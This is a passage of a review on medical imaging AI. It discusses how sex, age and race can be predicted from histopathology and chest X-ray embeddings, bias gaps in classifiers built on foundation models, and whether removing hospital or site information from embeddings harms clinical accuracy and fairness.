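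Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, reduced technical differences between slides by using 1.3 million slides from Mount Sinai in New York, which stains and scans its slides centrally. They trained attention-based classifiers on frozen embeddings, separately for each of up to 25 organs. Sex was the most predictable attribute, with a mean AUC of 0.828 across organs, followed by age group (0.733) and self-reported race (0.662). Balancing the demographic groups during training lowered these figures by less than 0.02.

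The signal varied widely between organs. Sex was easiest to predict from stomach tissue, with an AUC of 0.970, or 0.865 when the team trained on groups of cases with similar diagnoses. Race was easiest to predict from skin, with an AUC of 0.793. The age results may be slightly too high, because samples from the same patient could be in both the training and test data. Chen and colleagues do not identify the cause of any of these signals. Possible causes include tissue structure, the reasons for taking a sample, and remaining technical differences.

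*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.95–0.99, and it was 0.96–0.98 on images from another hospital, so a signature specific to one hospital can't explain the result. Features from a frozen network trained only to detect disease also predicted race, with an AUC of 0.86.

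*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022, journal version) tested whether variables that might explain how networks recognise race from images could predict it on their own. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55. For mammograms, breast density gave 0.54, and density and age together gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. Diagnoses were also poor predictors. These checks rule out each measured variable as the main explanation, but the networks may use a combination of features that nobody measured. Race is also a social category, so the cause need not be a biological difference between groups.

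Information about race or sex in an embedding doesn't prove that a diagnostic tool treats groups differently, so researchers need to measure accuracy for each group. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), Glocker, Jones and colleagues did this for Google's chest X-ray encoder, using 127,118 images from one public dataset. They resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates.

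Ten of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed a significant difference along the three main directions of variation in the foundation model's embeddings, compared with 4 of 12 for an ordinary network trained directly on the dataset. Classifiers built on the foundation model were also less accurate overall and had larger gaps between groups. Their score, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was about 11% below the average over all groups for Black patients when detecting fluid around the lungs, and about 7% below it for women when recognizing X-rays without disease.

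Glocker and colleagues argue that a frozen encoder is more likely to pass such biases on, because later training can't change its features. But their study doesn't show that the encoded race and sex caused the gaps. The two models also differed in pretraining data and training method, and disease may be harder to detect in some groups with one model's features.

### Whether to remove site information

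Many pathology researchers treat the site signature as a nuisance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* starts from the principle that a diagnosis should not depend on which laboratory prepared the tissue or which scanner digitized it. Kömen and colleagues likewise call for methods that reduce batch effects in embeddings or during pretraining. There is a strong case for removing purely technical differences, which have caused large errors in experiments with biased training data.

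The opposing concern is that an embedding with no site information may also lack clinical information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, examine this for demographic groups, but the mathematics also applies to hospitals. If embeddings have the same distribution at two hospitals, any classifier built on them gives a positive result to the same share of patients at both. Call that share $q$. With true tumor rates of 80% and 20%, the error rates must satisfy

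$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \;\ge\; |0.8 - q| + |q - 0.2| \;\ge\; 0.6.$$

If $q$ is 0.5, at least 30% of the results at each hospital are wrong, even if the original images showed every tumor clearly.

A weaker requirement is that embeddings match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This avoids the error bound but still doesn't account for severity. If one group's tumors are mostly advanced and another's mostly early, matching the groups' embedding distributions gives some advanced tumors in the first group the same embeddings as early tumors in the second. The classifier then assigns them the same risk, which could harm the patients with advanced disease. Petersen and colleagues conclude that removing group information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

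The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because methods differ in what they remove. The fine-tuning method SPECTRA learns from matched tiles of nearly the same tissue, so differences between hospitals' patients don't enter its training signal. Linear erasure with hospital labels removes whatever separates the hospitals' average embeddings, including a difference in tumor stage. Petersen and colleagues' objection therefore applies much more strongly to erasure than to SPECTRA.

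Even with matched images, some corrections can remove real differences between patients, because technical and clinical effects can point in similar directions. Yamashita and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.31 between the pattern of a scanner's bias and that of a psychiatric disorder. Subtracting a scanner's measured offset keeps the differences between its patients along the direction of that offset, but projecting the direction out removes them. In Rahbar's segmentation experiment, projecting out site directions at every stage of the encoder ruined the outlines of deep brain structures.

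A correction can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for a small group of patients. To detect this, a developer can compare error rates by age, sex, ancestry and disease stage before and after the correction, using patients from several hospitals. If almost all the patients in a group come from one hospital, the developer can't separate the correction's effect on the group from its effect on the hospital without adding patients from that group who were treated elsewhere.
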